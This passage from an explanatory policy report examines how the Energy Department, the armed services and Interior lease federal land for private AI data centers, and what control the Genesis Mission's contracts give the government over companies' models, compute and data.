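Brookfield has not announced an AI developer as a customer, which could help the department. If Brookfield has not yet committed to one, the department can still put security or testing conditions in the ground lease, and Brookfield can show them to prospective customers before anyone signs. At Portsmouth, by contrast, OpenAI's leases are already in place. If Brookfield has a customer it hasn't announced, the department may have less time to add conditions than it seems.

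Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said he had lobbied Energy Secretary Chris Wright for the project and thanked him for a "long-term commitment" from the federal government to back it. The announcement does not explain the commitment. Tamborrino reports that the companies and the department had signed a partnership but had not signed the lease by late August, and that state regulators must also approve the power contract.

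### Savannah River: still negotiating

On July 20, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center in South Carolina, with about 2 GW of on-site power generation. The power plant would start with natural gas and switch to nuclear energy later. The agency did not announce the cost, the completion date or where on the 310-square-mile site the project would be built.

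Amentum has done government work for decades. According to World Nuclear News, Amentum's partner for digital infrastructure is DC BLOX, a data center company. Neither company has named an AI developer as the customer. DC BLOX and Google both helped found an alliance to promote nuclear power in South Carolina, but that is very weak evidence that Google would rent the data center.

The site could suit government work because the agency there is responsible for nuclear weapons, which need a lot of computer simulation. But the agency promotes the project as a way to speed up AI and energy infrastructure, and its announcement mentions no government purchase. A commercial customer could use 1 GW to train a frontier model or run existing ones.

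The government has more room to bargain here than at Portsmouth. The lease is still under negotiation, the project has no announced AI customer, and the agency can divide the site into phases.

### Oak Ridge and Idaho

In August 2026, department spokesman Ben Williams told Pounds that the department was turning down the Oak Ridge proposals only for now, and he did not rule out a large data center there in the future.

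Oak Ridge seemed to offer the closest connection between a private cluster and government researchers, because one tract was beside the national laboratory. In February the laboratory created an institute to study data center efficiency and cooling, but this research program does not replace the declined projects.

As far as public reports show, the department has not announced a developer for Idaho since it paused its solicitations in January 2026. It may still be negotiating privately or may have dropped the idea. When Williams listed the department's priorities in August, he named only the Ohio and Kentucky sites.

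### How the projects compare with private clusters

The largest private AI data centers now running are probably at or somewhat above 1 GW. In late 2025, the research group Epoch AI forecast that several would reach that size in 2026, including one that Amazon was building for Anthropic in Indiana and xAI's second site in Memphis. Savannah River would be about as large as the leading private sites of 2026, and Paducah would be somewhat larger. But Paducah won't be complete until 2031 or later, and by then private companies will probably have built much larger sites.

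If SB Energy finished the Portsmouth campus today, it would be several times the size of any other AI site. Its 8 GW of computing could power roughly two to eight million chips, at one to a few kilowatts each. If the two federal buildings are no larger than average, they would have at most about 0.9 GW between them, close to today's largest clusters.

A company may split a large campus among many jobs, and serving a popular model can take as many chips as training it did, so size alone doesn't show what a cluster will be used for. OpenAI is the only customer to have stated its plans. It wants to use Portsmouth both for frontier training and to meet "growing demand for our products," so most of the campus could be serving ChatGPT on any given day.

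Officials also did not secure a public commitment to government research. In March the department said that the Portsmouth data center "could" support work on fusion, quantum computing and national security. Since then, OpenAI has leased all 17 planned buildings. Unless the government has an unpublished agreement, its scientists would have to get computing time from OpenAI or wait for SB Energy to build more.

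The federal sites are also only part of what the companies are building. OpenAI signed an earlier 1.2 GW lease with SB Energy in January 2026, and none of the 0.8 GW that SB Energy has under construction is at Portsmouth. An AI developer that disliked a condition attached to using federal land could move some of its training elsewhere, though perhaps not quickly if its other clusters were full.

### Objections and answers

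Pike County's commissioners approved outline terms with SB Energy on November 18, 2026. Negotiators had finished the document at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Six days later, about 100 people filled a county meeting room to hear about the deal and complain about the project. WKKJ reports that it was the first major open house a local government had held about the campus.

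Residents would have had a better chance of changing the terms before the vote, although the terms aren't binding and the commissioners published them for comment and promised to put residents' remarks on the public record. OpenAI says it will keep meeting with residents and write an "Ohio Community Compact" that turns its promises into measurable commitments. It also plans to report each year on local hiring, water and energy. Residents could use those reports to check on the company, but they couldn't enforce a promise that isn't in a contract.

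SB Energy would pay no property tax on the federal site because the government owns the land, according to Forster. The proposed county deal would also exempt each building from real property tax for 15 years. In return, Pike County and local bodies, including schools, would receive about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, plus $120 million in early payments that are due even if no building operates. The county estimates that these and other payments would total $3 billion to $4 billion if all 17 buildings are built. Some of this is still under discussion, including what SB Energy would guarantee in place of local sales tax.

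Opponents of data centers also worry that ordinary customers will pay for the new power supply. The department says SB Energy will pay for the transmission lines and accept a special rate that charges the project for new plants and lines whether or not it uses them. The campus is also supposed to cut its demand or supply backup power in emergencies. These promises would address much of the concern if state regulators write them into enforceable rates. But the campus would buy so much natural gas that it could still raise customers' bills by pushing up the regional gas price.

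OpenAI says the data center will recirculate its cooling water and, after the first filling, use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of workers. It plans to use the department's existing water system and publish the expected consumption once the design is final. It also promises to use much less than the old uranium plant, which is easy to meet because that plant was designed for 40 million gallons a day. The office comparison covers only the data center, and the gas plants may need their own cooling water.

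Cleanup of the Portsmouth plant will continue into the next decade, and Forster could not establish how much of the federal land was ready for construction. The department says that it is making the land safe to reuse and that SB Energy's money will speed up the work. The company can avoid most of the contaminated site by building on farmland, but it then loses one of the better arguments for the project, which is that the data center would replace an old industrial plant instead of changing the countryside.

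The department also still has to treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater at Paducah, ABC News reports. The department says the cleanup will continue alongside the data center.

Two counties around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. The moratoriums don't apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning, so they probably would not have blocked a project on either federal tract. Williams's only stated reason for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals was that the department was putting its resources into the other sites.

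## How do military and Interior Department lands differ?

By default, the government can revoke a lease on military land whenever it likes, a power that the Department of Energy's leasing statutes don't give it. The armed services can also take rent in electricity or computing instead of cash. The Interior Department has the most land but the least control over an AI company, because its main statute is about managing the land and contains little about what tenants make there.

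### The military's leasing statute

The armed services lease land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the statute that Trump named for military sites in his July 2025 order. It lets the secretary of a military department lease property that the department controls and does not need "for the time," as long as the property is not "excess," meaning that the military no longer needs it at all. In practice, the statute covers land that a base isn't using but wants to keep. The Army calls a long lease of such land an enhanced use lease.

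Two default rules favor the government. A lease may run for no more than five years, and it must let the secretary revoke it at any time. The secretary can waive either rule after finding that this would promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Five years is too short for a data center, so the services have offered 25 to 50 years. Waiving the revocation rule requires a separate finding, and neither the Air Force's October 2025 notice nor the Army's January 2026 notice mentions one.

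The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include repairs, new buildings or electricity for the base. It can also include other services "relating to activities that will occur on the leased property," which would easily cover computing at a data center. The Energy Department has to argue that much vaguer wording allows the same kind of payment.

Cash rent would be less useful to an officer who wanted computing. It goes into a special Treasury account, and the military can spend it only as Congress appropriates, on purposes such as construction, maintenance, utilities and leased facilities. At least half must be available to the base that earned it. Computing isn't a listed purpose, although a lawyer might argue that a hall of servers is a leased facility.

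Congress also barred military leases from committing the Defense Department to pay a tenant more than $500,000 a year. The Army needs a separate contract if it wants to buy a large amount of computing from its tenant.

Most leases this long require competitive bidding. The military must also report a lease to the Armed Services committees if the estimated rent is above $750,000 a year.

### Five offers since October 2025

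| Offer | Land | Lease | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | About 3,100 acres at five bases | Up to 50 years | No proposals for Arnold; no public result for the other four |
| Army, January 2026 | Parts of four bases | 50 years | Two companies chosen for exclusive negotiations |
| Air Force, April 2026 | 4,700 acres at three Alaska installations | Long-term | No public result |
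| Army, June 2026 | Land for private power plants | Long-term | No public result |
| Army, November 2026 | Parts of nine bases | 25 years, may be extended | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

The Air Force was the first to offer land, at Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Edwards accounted for more than 2,100 acres, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. The Department of the Air Force asked for projects that would need over 100 MW of new power and cost at least $500 million. Under Trump's order, meeting either one is enough.

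The Air Force wanted payment for the land and first refusal on the output of any power plant the tenant built there. In Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*, officials explained that this right would apply during a grid outage and that the base would negotiate separately for any power it took. The data centers would mainly serve commercial customers. Officials reserved no computing capacity for the military, so any military office that wanted some would have to make its own deal.

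The offer at Arnold failed. Miller reported in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* that the companies in the competition had told the Air Force they would not bid for the Tennessee land by the May 29 deadline, but he gave no reason. By then the Air Force had made its second offer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* describes that offer, which covered 12 parcels at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station.

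The Army is further along, having offered land in January 2026 at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Hood and Fort Bliss in Texas. It aimed to maximize its financial return, according to its *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). Bidders had to plan for at least 100 MW of their own on-site generation, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships.

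On March 26 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and the data center operator CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, giving each company a period of exclusive negotiation. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) sets fiscal year 2027, which ends next September, as the target for first operations at Fort Bliss, and fiscal 2029 for Dugway. The Fort Bliss date looks optimistic because neither lease appears to be final. Each company is expected to invest billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Neither has publicly named an AI developer as its customer.

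In its later offers, the Army put electricity first. In June it invited companies to build power plants on its land and sell the electricity to the commercial grid, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026). A plant built under the November offer must meet the 14-day rule and be able to restore the base's electricity within an hour of a grid failure. Cook notes that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to last three months without outside supplies, so a tenant that met only the minimum would leave its base far short of that.

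A first claim on electricity gives the military some influence over the cluster, because the base gets power before the computers do in a blackout. But a base uses far less power than a large cluster, so the tenant could probably keep most of its machines running. The claim also gives officials no reason to look at what those machines are doing.

### Would the military get any computing?

The Army is more interested in computing than the Air Force is. According to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, the Army prefers payment in kind to cash, and this could include access to computing power. An Army spokesman said developers could sell excess capacity, which suggests the Army expects to take a share first.

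That share could be tiny if the Army asks only for the value of the land. If the Fort Bliss tract is worth $20,000 an acre and rents for 6 percent of its value each year, the annual rent would be about $1.7 million. If an AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 a year, the Army would get the use of roughly 75 chips in a cluster that might have hundreds of thousands. Land worth ten times as much would pay for fewer than 800. Fair market value is a minimum, so the Army could demand more, but bidders would count the extra computing as part of the price. Payments under the lease, which are limited to $500,000, could cover at most about 23 more chips for a year.

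In November the Army added a preference for certain types of data center, which could matter more than the rent. Its first choice is a hardened, physically isolated campus suitable for Top Secret work and built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' construction standard for places that handle their most sensitive secrets, J News Network reports. Its second choice is a large commercial AI center, where cooling and other overhead should use no more than 15 percent as much power as the computers themselves.

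A Top Secret campus would have few possible customers outside the government and its contractors, so its design would reserve much of the capacity for them. But a developer would have to spend billions on a building for one main customer, and the lease can't commit that customer to buying much. Most developers will probably want a computing contract first or will bid to build an ordinary commercial campus instead.

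A separate contract would also give the military more control than the lease does. Doran, Morton and colleagues, lawyers at Perkins Coie, explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) that ordinary federal contracts typically include cybersecurity standards, incident reporting and audit rights. But these terms apply to work done for the government, and would not normally give it access to a model that the AI developer was training for itself in the next hall.

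### Interior's rights of way and leases

The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 gives a data center company two main ways to use land managed by Interior's Bureau of Land Management.

The first is a right of way, permission to use public land for a particular purpose. Congress listed the purposes, including roads, water pipes, power plants, power lines and communications systems, and ended with a catch-all for other necessary systems or facilities that are in the public interest. The list clearly covers the Nevada developer's solar farm but not a data center, for which the bureau could rely on the catch-all. Courts usually read such phrases to cover only things similar to those listed before them, and opponents would argue that a building full of computers is nothing like a road or a pipeline. The bureau could reply that a power plant is also a large building that stays in one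 place. Groetzinger has questioned whether the Nevada approval was legal.

The second route is a lease, under another part of the act that lets Interior use leases and permits to regulate how people occupy and develop public land. The bureau's rules allow leases for industrial and commercial projects that no other law covers. A lease fits a data center better than the first route does, but it is slower because the bureau normally has to publish a notice, consider competing bids and check the project against its plan for the area.

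Under either route, the company normally pays fair market value in cash. The bureau can charge less for a right of way if the holder provides a valuable benefit to the public or to Interior's programs, so a company might offer computing to government geologists in exchange for a lower charge. This gives Interior a much weaker basis for accepting payment in kind than the military has.

The bureau can also suspend or end a lease or right of way if the company breaks its terms, but it generally has to give notice and a hearing first. It has no general power to take the land back at will. The conditions Congress intended for a right of way concern scenery, wildlife, public safety, federal property and the surrounding land. The bureau could easily limit a data center's water use, but it would have trouble connecting a rule about model weights to any of those subjects. The provision on leases is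 broader, but it also concerns land use.

The Washington Sun reported in September 2026 that data center proposals covered 17,600 acres of public land in six western states. This is an estimate without the bureau's case files to confirm it, but it looks plausible. Groetzinger's October count of at least 16 proposals would make the average about 1,100 acres, and the Idaho campus near Twin Falls alone would account for a fifth of the total. The buildings would cover much less. The Nevada data center needs only 80 acres, and companies usually apply for more land than they need.

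### How the three routes compare

The Energy Department's column below relies mainly on its terms for Oak Ridge.

| | Energy Department | Military | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the lease early | For security or foreign-influence risks the tenant can't reduce; the draft lease adds a national emergency or a change of mission | At any time, unless the secretary gives up that right | For broken terms, usually after notice and a hearing |
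| Fence and guards | Tenant builds a fence if asked; some plots are inside a laboratory's fence | Separate fence if feasible at Air Force bases; otherwise base security rules | Normally the company's own |
| Payment in kind | Allowed under the Hall Amendment; doubtful under the Atomic Energy Act alone | Allowed, and broad enough for computing | Possible discount on a right of way for a public benefit |
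| Reserved use | None required | Electricity in an outage; computing still under negotiation at the Army's first two sites | None in the statute |
| Legal basis for conditions on AI | Strong under the Hall Amendment | Strong, because terms may promote the national defense | Weak |

Military land offers less of a security advantage than one might expect. Edwards Air Force Base advertised "military-patrolled federal property," but the Air Force also told companies that it would try to move the fence so that their workers wouldn't have to pass through base security. A data center on a base could therefore end up outside the area that the military guards. The Army expected its tenants to provide their own fencing, police and fire protection, according to Strategic Partnerships. If a fence can't be moved, the base decides who gets in, which gives it real power over a tenant with thousands of construction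 workers. Neither arrangement would stop a hacker from copying model weights over the internet.

The military has the strongest formal power over a tenant. A secretary who kept the right to revoke a lease could threaten to end it over almost anything, including the tenant's refusal to let the government test a model. Because the tenant accepted that right when it signed, it would have little claim for damages. The secretary could also write security and testing conditions into the lease under the same national defense wording.

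### The cost of a revocable lease

Lenders would strongly object to a lease that the Army can revoke at any time, because the borrower could lose the land before repaying the loan. So the secretary will probably have to give up that right or limit it to cases such as war or a serious breach of the lease, which would largely eliminate the military's main advantage over the Energy Department.

In January, the Army told bidders that they could not negotiate the lease's substantive terms. A company that objected to the revocation clause or the lack of protection for its lender was supposed to accept those terms or not bid. The two companies chosen in March are now negotiating leases and other terms, so the rule may have been less strict than it sounded.

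Other lease terms also worry lenders. Analysts told CoStar that payment in kind makes a project's income harder to predict and value than cash rent does. Stav Gaon of Academy Securities, an investment bank, also warned about leases that reset the rent to market value partway through. He said tenants had gotten into financial trouble after such resets in the past. A successful data center could raise the value of the land around it, which would increase its own rent at the reset.

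The evidence on bidders is thin but not encouraging. Arnold attracted no bidders. The Army offered land at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg in January and again in November, so the first round evidently did not use all the land there. The Army has not published how many bids it received. Companies may have found the power supply poor or the sites too remote, and private land has simpler terms. Doran and colleagues note that federal leases usually give the agency more inspection rights and require more restoration at the end than private ground leases do. They suggest that leasing federal land may be too slow for the pace at which companies want to build.

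In November the Army cut the lease from 50 years to 25, which gave it an earlier chance to renegotiate. The shorter term is a drawback for lenders, but perhaps a tolerable one, since OpenAI's leases at Portsmouth last only 20 years.

### Objections from conservationists, neighbors and the military's own side

In November 2026, Veterans for Public Lands asked Interior to pause new data centers on federal land until protections for land and resources are in place. The nonpartisan group, which former service members founded to protect places like national parks, also wants the new Congress to pass a moratorium within its first 100 days, according to EconoTimes' *Veterans Group Urges Interior to Pause Data Center Projects on Federal Land* (2026). The Army published its nine-base offer shortly afterward. The group was still making its case in December, as Kime (2026) reported in *Veterans call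 for protecting public lands amid data center push*.

Interior does not seem to have answered the group publicly. The administration's general answer is in Trump's July order, published in the Federal Register, which says the purpose of federal land is to serve "the prosperity and security of the American people." That justifies building on some public land, but it doesn't help decide which land, and the veterans are asking for rules for choosing it.

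Near military bases, the complaints are more local. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition, but local leaders may be powerless* (2026) reports that one possible data center site near Eielson in Alaska includes part of a recreation area for military families. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, expected a data center at Fort Hood to affect nearby Copperas Cove and some of its water. In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, he also worried that payment in kind would benefit the base while the surrounding area lost tax revenue and had to build more infrastructure.

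The leasing statute addresses part of his worry by letting state and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the land. The Army replied that it follows environmental law and considers the effects on the community when it picks parcels. It had already cut the Fort Bliss tract for cultural and environmental reasons. In November it added that projects should avoid drawing on aquifers and that their overall effect on the water supply must be neutral or better. The Air Force requires bidders to show how they would protect the supply and price of power and water for their neighbors.

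The military-readiness objection is that a base may need its land back. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) reported that the plan raised questions about security, ethics and land use. The Air Force tests its new B-21 bomber at Edwards, which has most of the land in the first offer. Allowing outsiders near a secret aircraft is an obvious risk, and a large private AI cluster might also give an enemy another reason to attack the base.

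The Air Force says it will choose projects that minimize the risk to its missions, and the Army wants data centers that don't conflict with work on the rest of the base. Officials can judge those risks reasonably well for the next few years, but they can't know what the Air Force will be testing at Edwards in 2070, when a 50-year lease would still be running. Congress dealt with that problem by letting the secretary revoke a lease at any time, but lenders will want the secretary to give up that right.

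## What does the Genesis Mission give the government?

The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's program for speeding up science with AI. It gives the government access to companies' models and computers. Officials also get a say in who may use a model that a company builds with a national laboratory's data, but almost no say over the models that companies train for themselves.

### Aims, leaders and money

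Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and told the Energy Department to use the government's scientific data to train AI models and create agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The goal is to double American scientific productivity and impact within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), though such a gain seems hard to measure.

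Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, provides "general leadership" for the Genesis Mission, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries it out in his department, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, is the mission's director.

The order provided no money and does not require any company to take part. In December 2025 the department made its first awards, worth $320 million and largely for the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In March 2026 it offered another $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. By October it had chosen 297 projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes 12 larger second-phase awards among them, worth $159 million in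 total. One of the 12 teams will build a simulation of a fusion device, and another will design microchips for space and other extreme environments.

### The American Science and Security Platform

Most of the order is about the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that the Energy Department runs. The platform has four main parts.

The first is computing power from the laboratories' supercomputers and secure commercial clouds. Trump asked for enough to train large models as well as run them.

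The second is scientific data. The Platform is meant to combine open datasets, federal collections, proprietary data, and synthetic data that the department's computers generate. This data would be the hardest part for companies to get elsewhere, but much of it is not ready. Gil said in November 2026 that preparing existing datasets for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

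The third part is the AI. The order calls for foundation models (general models that users can adapt to many tasks) in each field of science, and for agents that explore designs and evaluate experiments. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, received $30 million of the first awards to work on such models. Research teams can also use models and software that companies supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

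The last part is automated laboratories, where an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. The Potomac Officers Club reports that the United States and Japan began a $1 billion research effort in June 2026, with laboratory systems of this kind as its first project.

Trump set a deadline for most of this work but did not require the department to publish the results, so outsiders can check only some of it.

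| Deadline | Task | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science challenges | Done by March at the latest; the list has since grown from 26 to 33 |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing, including companies' | Unclear |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data | Unclear |
| July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' robotic facilities | Unclear |
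| August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | Probably; the department was offering research teams access in July |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president | Unclear; the department published a fact sheet that day |

The order also required the department to write standard agreements with outside partners, policies on who owns the results, and strict rules on access to data. These tasks had no deadline, though they matter most for the government's control over AI.

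### What the companies signed

In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. These were memoranda of understanding, in which two sides typically describe what they hope to do and leave money and duties for later contracts. OpenAI, for example, described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with further agreements to follow once the two sides had identified projects.

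A memorandum like that does not entitle the government to a particular model, a fixed price or a set number of chips. A company that stopped cooperating would annoy the department but probably would not breach a contract.

The companies have since made more specific promises. The department created the Genesis Mission Consortium in May 2026 to bring in private partners, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The consortium had about 40 participating organizations in July and about 70 by November, Gil told Wilkinson. Burt's July figure of more than 340 members seems to count everyone taking part in the research awards. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. It is unclear how much of this scientists have used.

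Microsoft says about $40 million of its $60 million share is credit for its cloud and AI services, which researchers can spend over three years. The other $20 million pays for engineering and for help adopting the services. Burt called the sum "a mere drop in the bucket."

Credits also leave Microsoft in control. It owns the machines, decides which models to offer on them and sets the terms of use, so the researchers are effectively customers. When the three years end, a laboratory that has built its work around Microsoft's tools will have to start paying or move its work elsewhere.

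The government has more control when a company installs a model on a government machine. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A laboratory that hosts a model can decide who logs in and keep its own records of what users do.

### The new laboratory supercomputers

The department has also made deals with chipmakers for machines inside its laboratories. The first, Lux, is at Oak Ridge and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with AMD. It was open to users by November 2026 for work ranging from nuclear fusion to weather prediction, according to Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Lux entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 14th place, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The list ranks machines by a conventional scientific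 calculation, so the position is only a rough guide to how well Lux trains AI.

The other machines in the table come from plans that the department and its partners announced in October 2025.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | Chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | AMD MI355X | Running by November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise | AMD MI430X | Planned for 2028 |
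| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No date given |

The laboratories traditionally bought or leased their supercomputers and decided who used them. Under the AMD deal, however, an official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Most questions about control depend on who owns Lux and how the partners divide its time, and both are unclear. If AMD owns Lux and the department has a contractual right to half of it, the department can set its own scientists' priorities but could not claim AMD's half in a crisis without another legal power.

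Even a half share of Solstice would give the government 50,000 chips, while the rent on a valuable tract of Army land might pay for fewer than 800. But the laboratory machines are small compared with the private campuses. Solstice would have 1 to 5 percent as many chips as OpenAI's planned Portsmouth campus could power. Gil has been vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

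### The sample agreement

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of model contracts posted on March 31, is the best evidence of what the department asks of its partners. DE-FOA-0003612 is the call for research proposals under which the department selected the July projects. An other transaction agreement is a federal contract outside the ordinary rules for purchases and grants, so the two sides can negotiate most of its terms. The department cites as its authority 42 U.S.C. 7256, which also contains the Hall Amendment on leases. The signed agreements may differ from the samples, which have many blanks and alternatives.

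In one version, the department pays the research team as it reaches milestones. The team first signs its internal agreements within 90 days of the award, then cleans and organizes the data, and finally builds the model. The finished model goes to other scientists through the American Science Cloud, a shared computing system that Congress funded in 2025. An optional passage would require the team to show that people can interpret and control the model and that it resists attack. In the other version, the department covers the team's costs as they arise.

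The parties choose between two sets of data rules. Under the open rules, the government gets unlimited rights in everything the team delivers and may publish it or give it to anyone. Under the proprietary rules, a company can mark the data and model it produces as protected for a set number of years. The suggested period in the template for projects with a laboratory is five years. During that period, the government may use the protected material and show it to its contractors in confidence. Afterward, the government has unlimited rights. A company also keeps longer protection for trade-secret data it developed earlier at its own expense.

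**Ownership.** Each side owns what it develops alone, and they share what they develop together. That rule is hard to apply to fine-tuning, in which someone takes an existing model and trains it further on new data. The result contains the original developer's work as well as whatever the model has learned from the laboratory. The template offers three solutions:

| Option | Who owns the fine-tuned model | Limits |
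|---|---|---|
| A | Whoever did the fine-tuning owns the weights | The license of the original model still applies |
| B | The company and the laboratory own the weights jointly | They still need licenses for any earlier work inside the model |
| C | The company owns the task-specific weights; the laboratory owns the architecture and training code | Each licenses the other for the project and for government purposes |

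A frontier developer would probably insist on Option A. It would be unlikely to give a laboratory the architecture of its main commercial model, so Option C makes more sense when the partners build a model from scratch.

**Licenses.** Whoever owns the model, the government keeps a free, permanent license to use what the project produces, within the limits on protected data. A separate clause sets out two options for who may deploy the model in the United States. Under the first, the company may deploy it, and the department and the laboratory agree not to distribute unpublished material outside the government for two years, except to contractors who promise secrecy. Under the second, the department and the laboratory may deploy it, and the company may use the model but not distribute it.

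The license to the company's original model is much weaker. It covers only work on the project, the company can revoke it, and it ends with the project unless there is a new agreement.

**Security and safety.** The parties must limit access to people who need it, log what they do, and report security incidents to each other. They may use only cloud services that both have approved and that cannot keep the data or train on it. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure, they must try to make it misbehave (red-team it) and assess its safety before release. They may then restrict access or decide not to release it. They must also keep enough records to reproduce the training and support a safety audit.

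**Foreign access.** The company needs the department's written approval before it gives unpublished results to any organization with owners from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus, and the department can add countries on its own. For two years after the project, the company also needs approval for other foreign-owned organizations. Neither restriction applies to a free license to the general public, an exception that looks like a concession to open science but leaves a large gap in the security rules. A company that could not license its model to a French firm could still publish it for everyone, including people in China, if the laboratory agreed and the safety and export rules allowed it.

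Each side sends planned publications to the other, which has 30 days to object. The publishing side must consider any objections, but it has to accept them only if the publication would reveal protected or controlled information.

**Ending the agreement.** Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If the department does so, it owes at most part of the payment for the work under way. The department can also end the agreement over a missed milestone, a serious breach, or a foreign risk it can't sufficiently reduce. The data rights and foreign-access rules continue after the agreement ends.

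### Compared with a ground lease

The Oak Ridge lease terms do not cover model weights, while the sample agreement has rules on who owns them, who may copy them and when they must be tested. The terms differ because the government contributes different things. A data center tenant needs land and power, which it can find elsewhere, while a research partner wants laboratory data, experiments and the people who understand them, and sometimes time on the laboratory's computer. A laboratory would be unlikely to share unpublished data without discussing the model trained on it.

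The government also deals directly with the company that builds the model, rather than through a site developer. The company must copy the foreign-access rules into every subcontract that might involve unpublished data. The Oak Ridge terms did not expressly require this for their foreign-influence rules.

The red-teaming clause comes closer than anything else in these programs to the testing Biden wanted from tenants, but it covers only models a project produces, and the project's own members do the testing. If OpenAI joined a project on battery chemistry, the laboratory would have rights over the battery model but not over the next version of ChatGPT.

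The department's awards are too small to make a large AI developer change its security practices. The largest July award is $60 million over three years, and such a developer can lease a gigawatt of computing. Special access to laboratory data may be worth more to a developer, and the department could still offer it to a tenant at Paducah or Savannah River in return for a testing or security clause in the lease. It has not announced such an offer.

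### An example: a model trained on reactor data

Suppose an AI developer wins an award to predict how metals age inside nuclear reactors. It takes its own commercial model and fine-tunes it on a laboratory's unpublished test results, some of which fall under export controls. The two sides have chosen the proprietary data rules, with five years of protection, and Option A on ownership. (The results are not "Restricted Data," a legal category of nuclear secrets that the sample agreement would not be suitable for.)

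The laboratory must first authorize the use of the export-controlled results in writing. The developer may then use the laboratory's data only for the project, so it can't train its next general model on them. The developer must keep logs of the project's training runs, but the rule is difficult to enforce because nothing in the sample lets the laboratory inspect the developer's other training data.

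Under Option A, the developer owns the new weights. During the project, both sides can use the model for the work and for their own noncommercial research.

The deployment clause determines whether the developer can sell the improved model. A developer that holds the deployment license can offer the model to an American reactor builder after coordinating with the laboratory and meeting the export and safety rules. If the laboratory holds the license instead, the developer can't distribute the model. A laboratory that cares about control should pay at least as much attention to this clause as to ownership.

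Among foreign customers, a French utility would need the department's approval for the first two years after the project, and a Chinese one would always need it. The sample does not make clear whether a foreign customer would need approval just to send questions to the model over the internet. It restricts access to unpublished data, and its definition of AI products includes a model's outputs, so the department could argue that the restrictions cover the model's answers. The developer would want to settle that before signing.

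The Navy, which runs its own reactors, could use the model under the government's permanent license. But the new weights are an altered copy of the developer's commercial model, and the license to that model ends with the project. The Navy might argue that a permanent right to the new model must include a right to the original model it was built from. The developer would disagree. It could also have kept the weights on its own servers and given the laboratory access over the internet. To avoid the problem, the laboratory should get a lasting license to the original model before it hands over any data.

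The government could give the weights to a rival AI developer only after five years, when it gets unlimited rights in what the project delivered. Export controls would still apply, as would the same argument about the original model. By then the model will probably be worth very little, though the laboratory's data may still be valuable.

### Criticisms and replies

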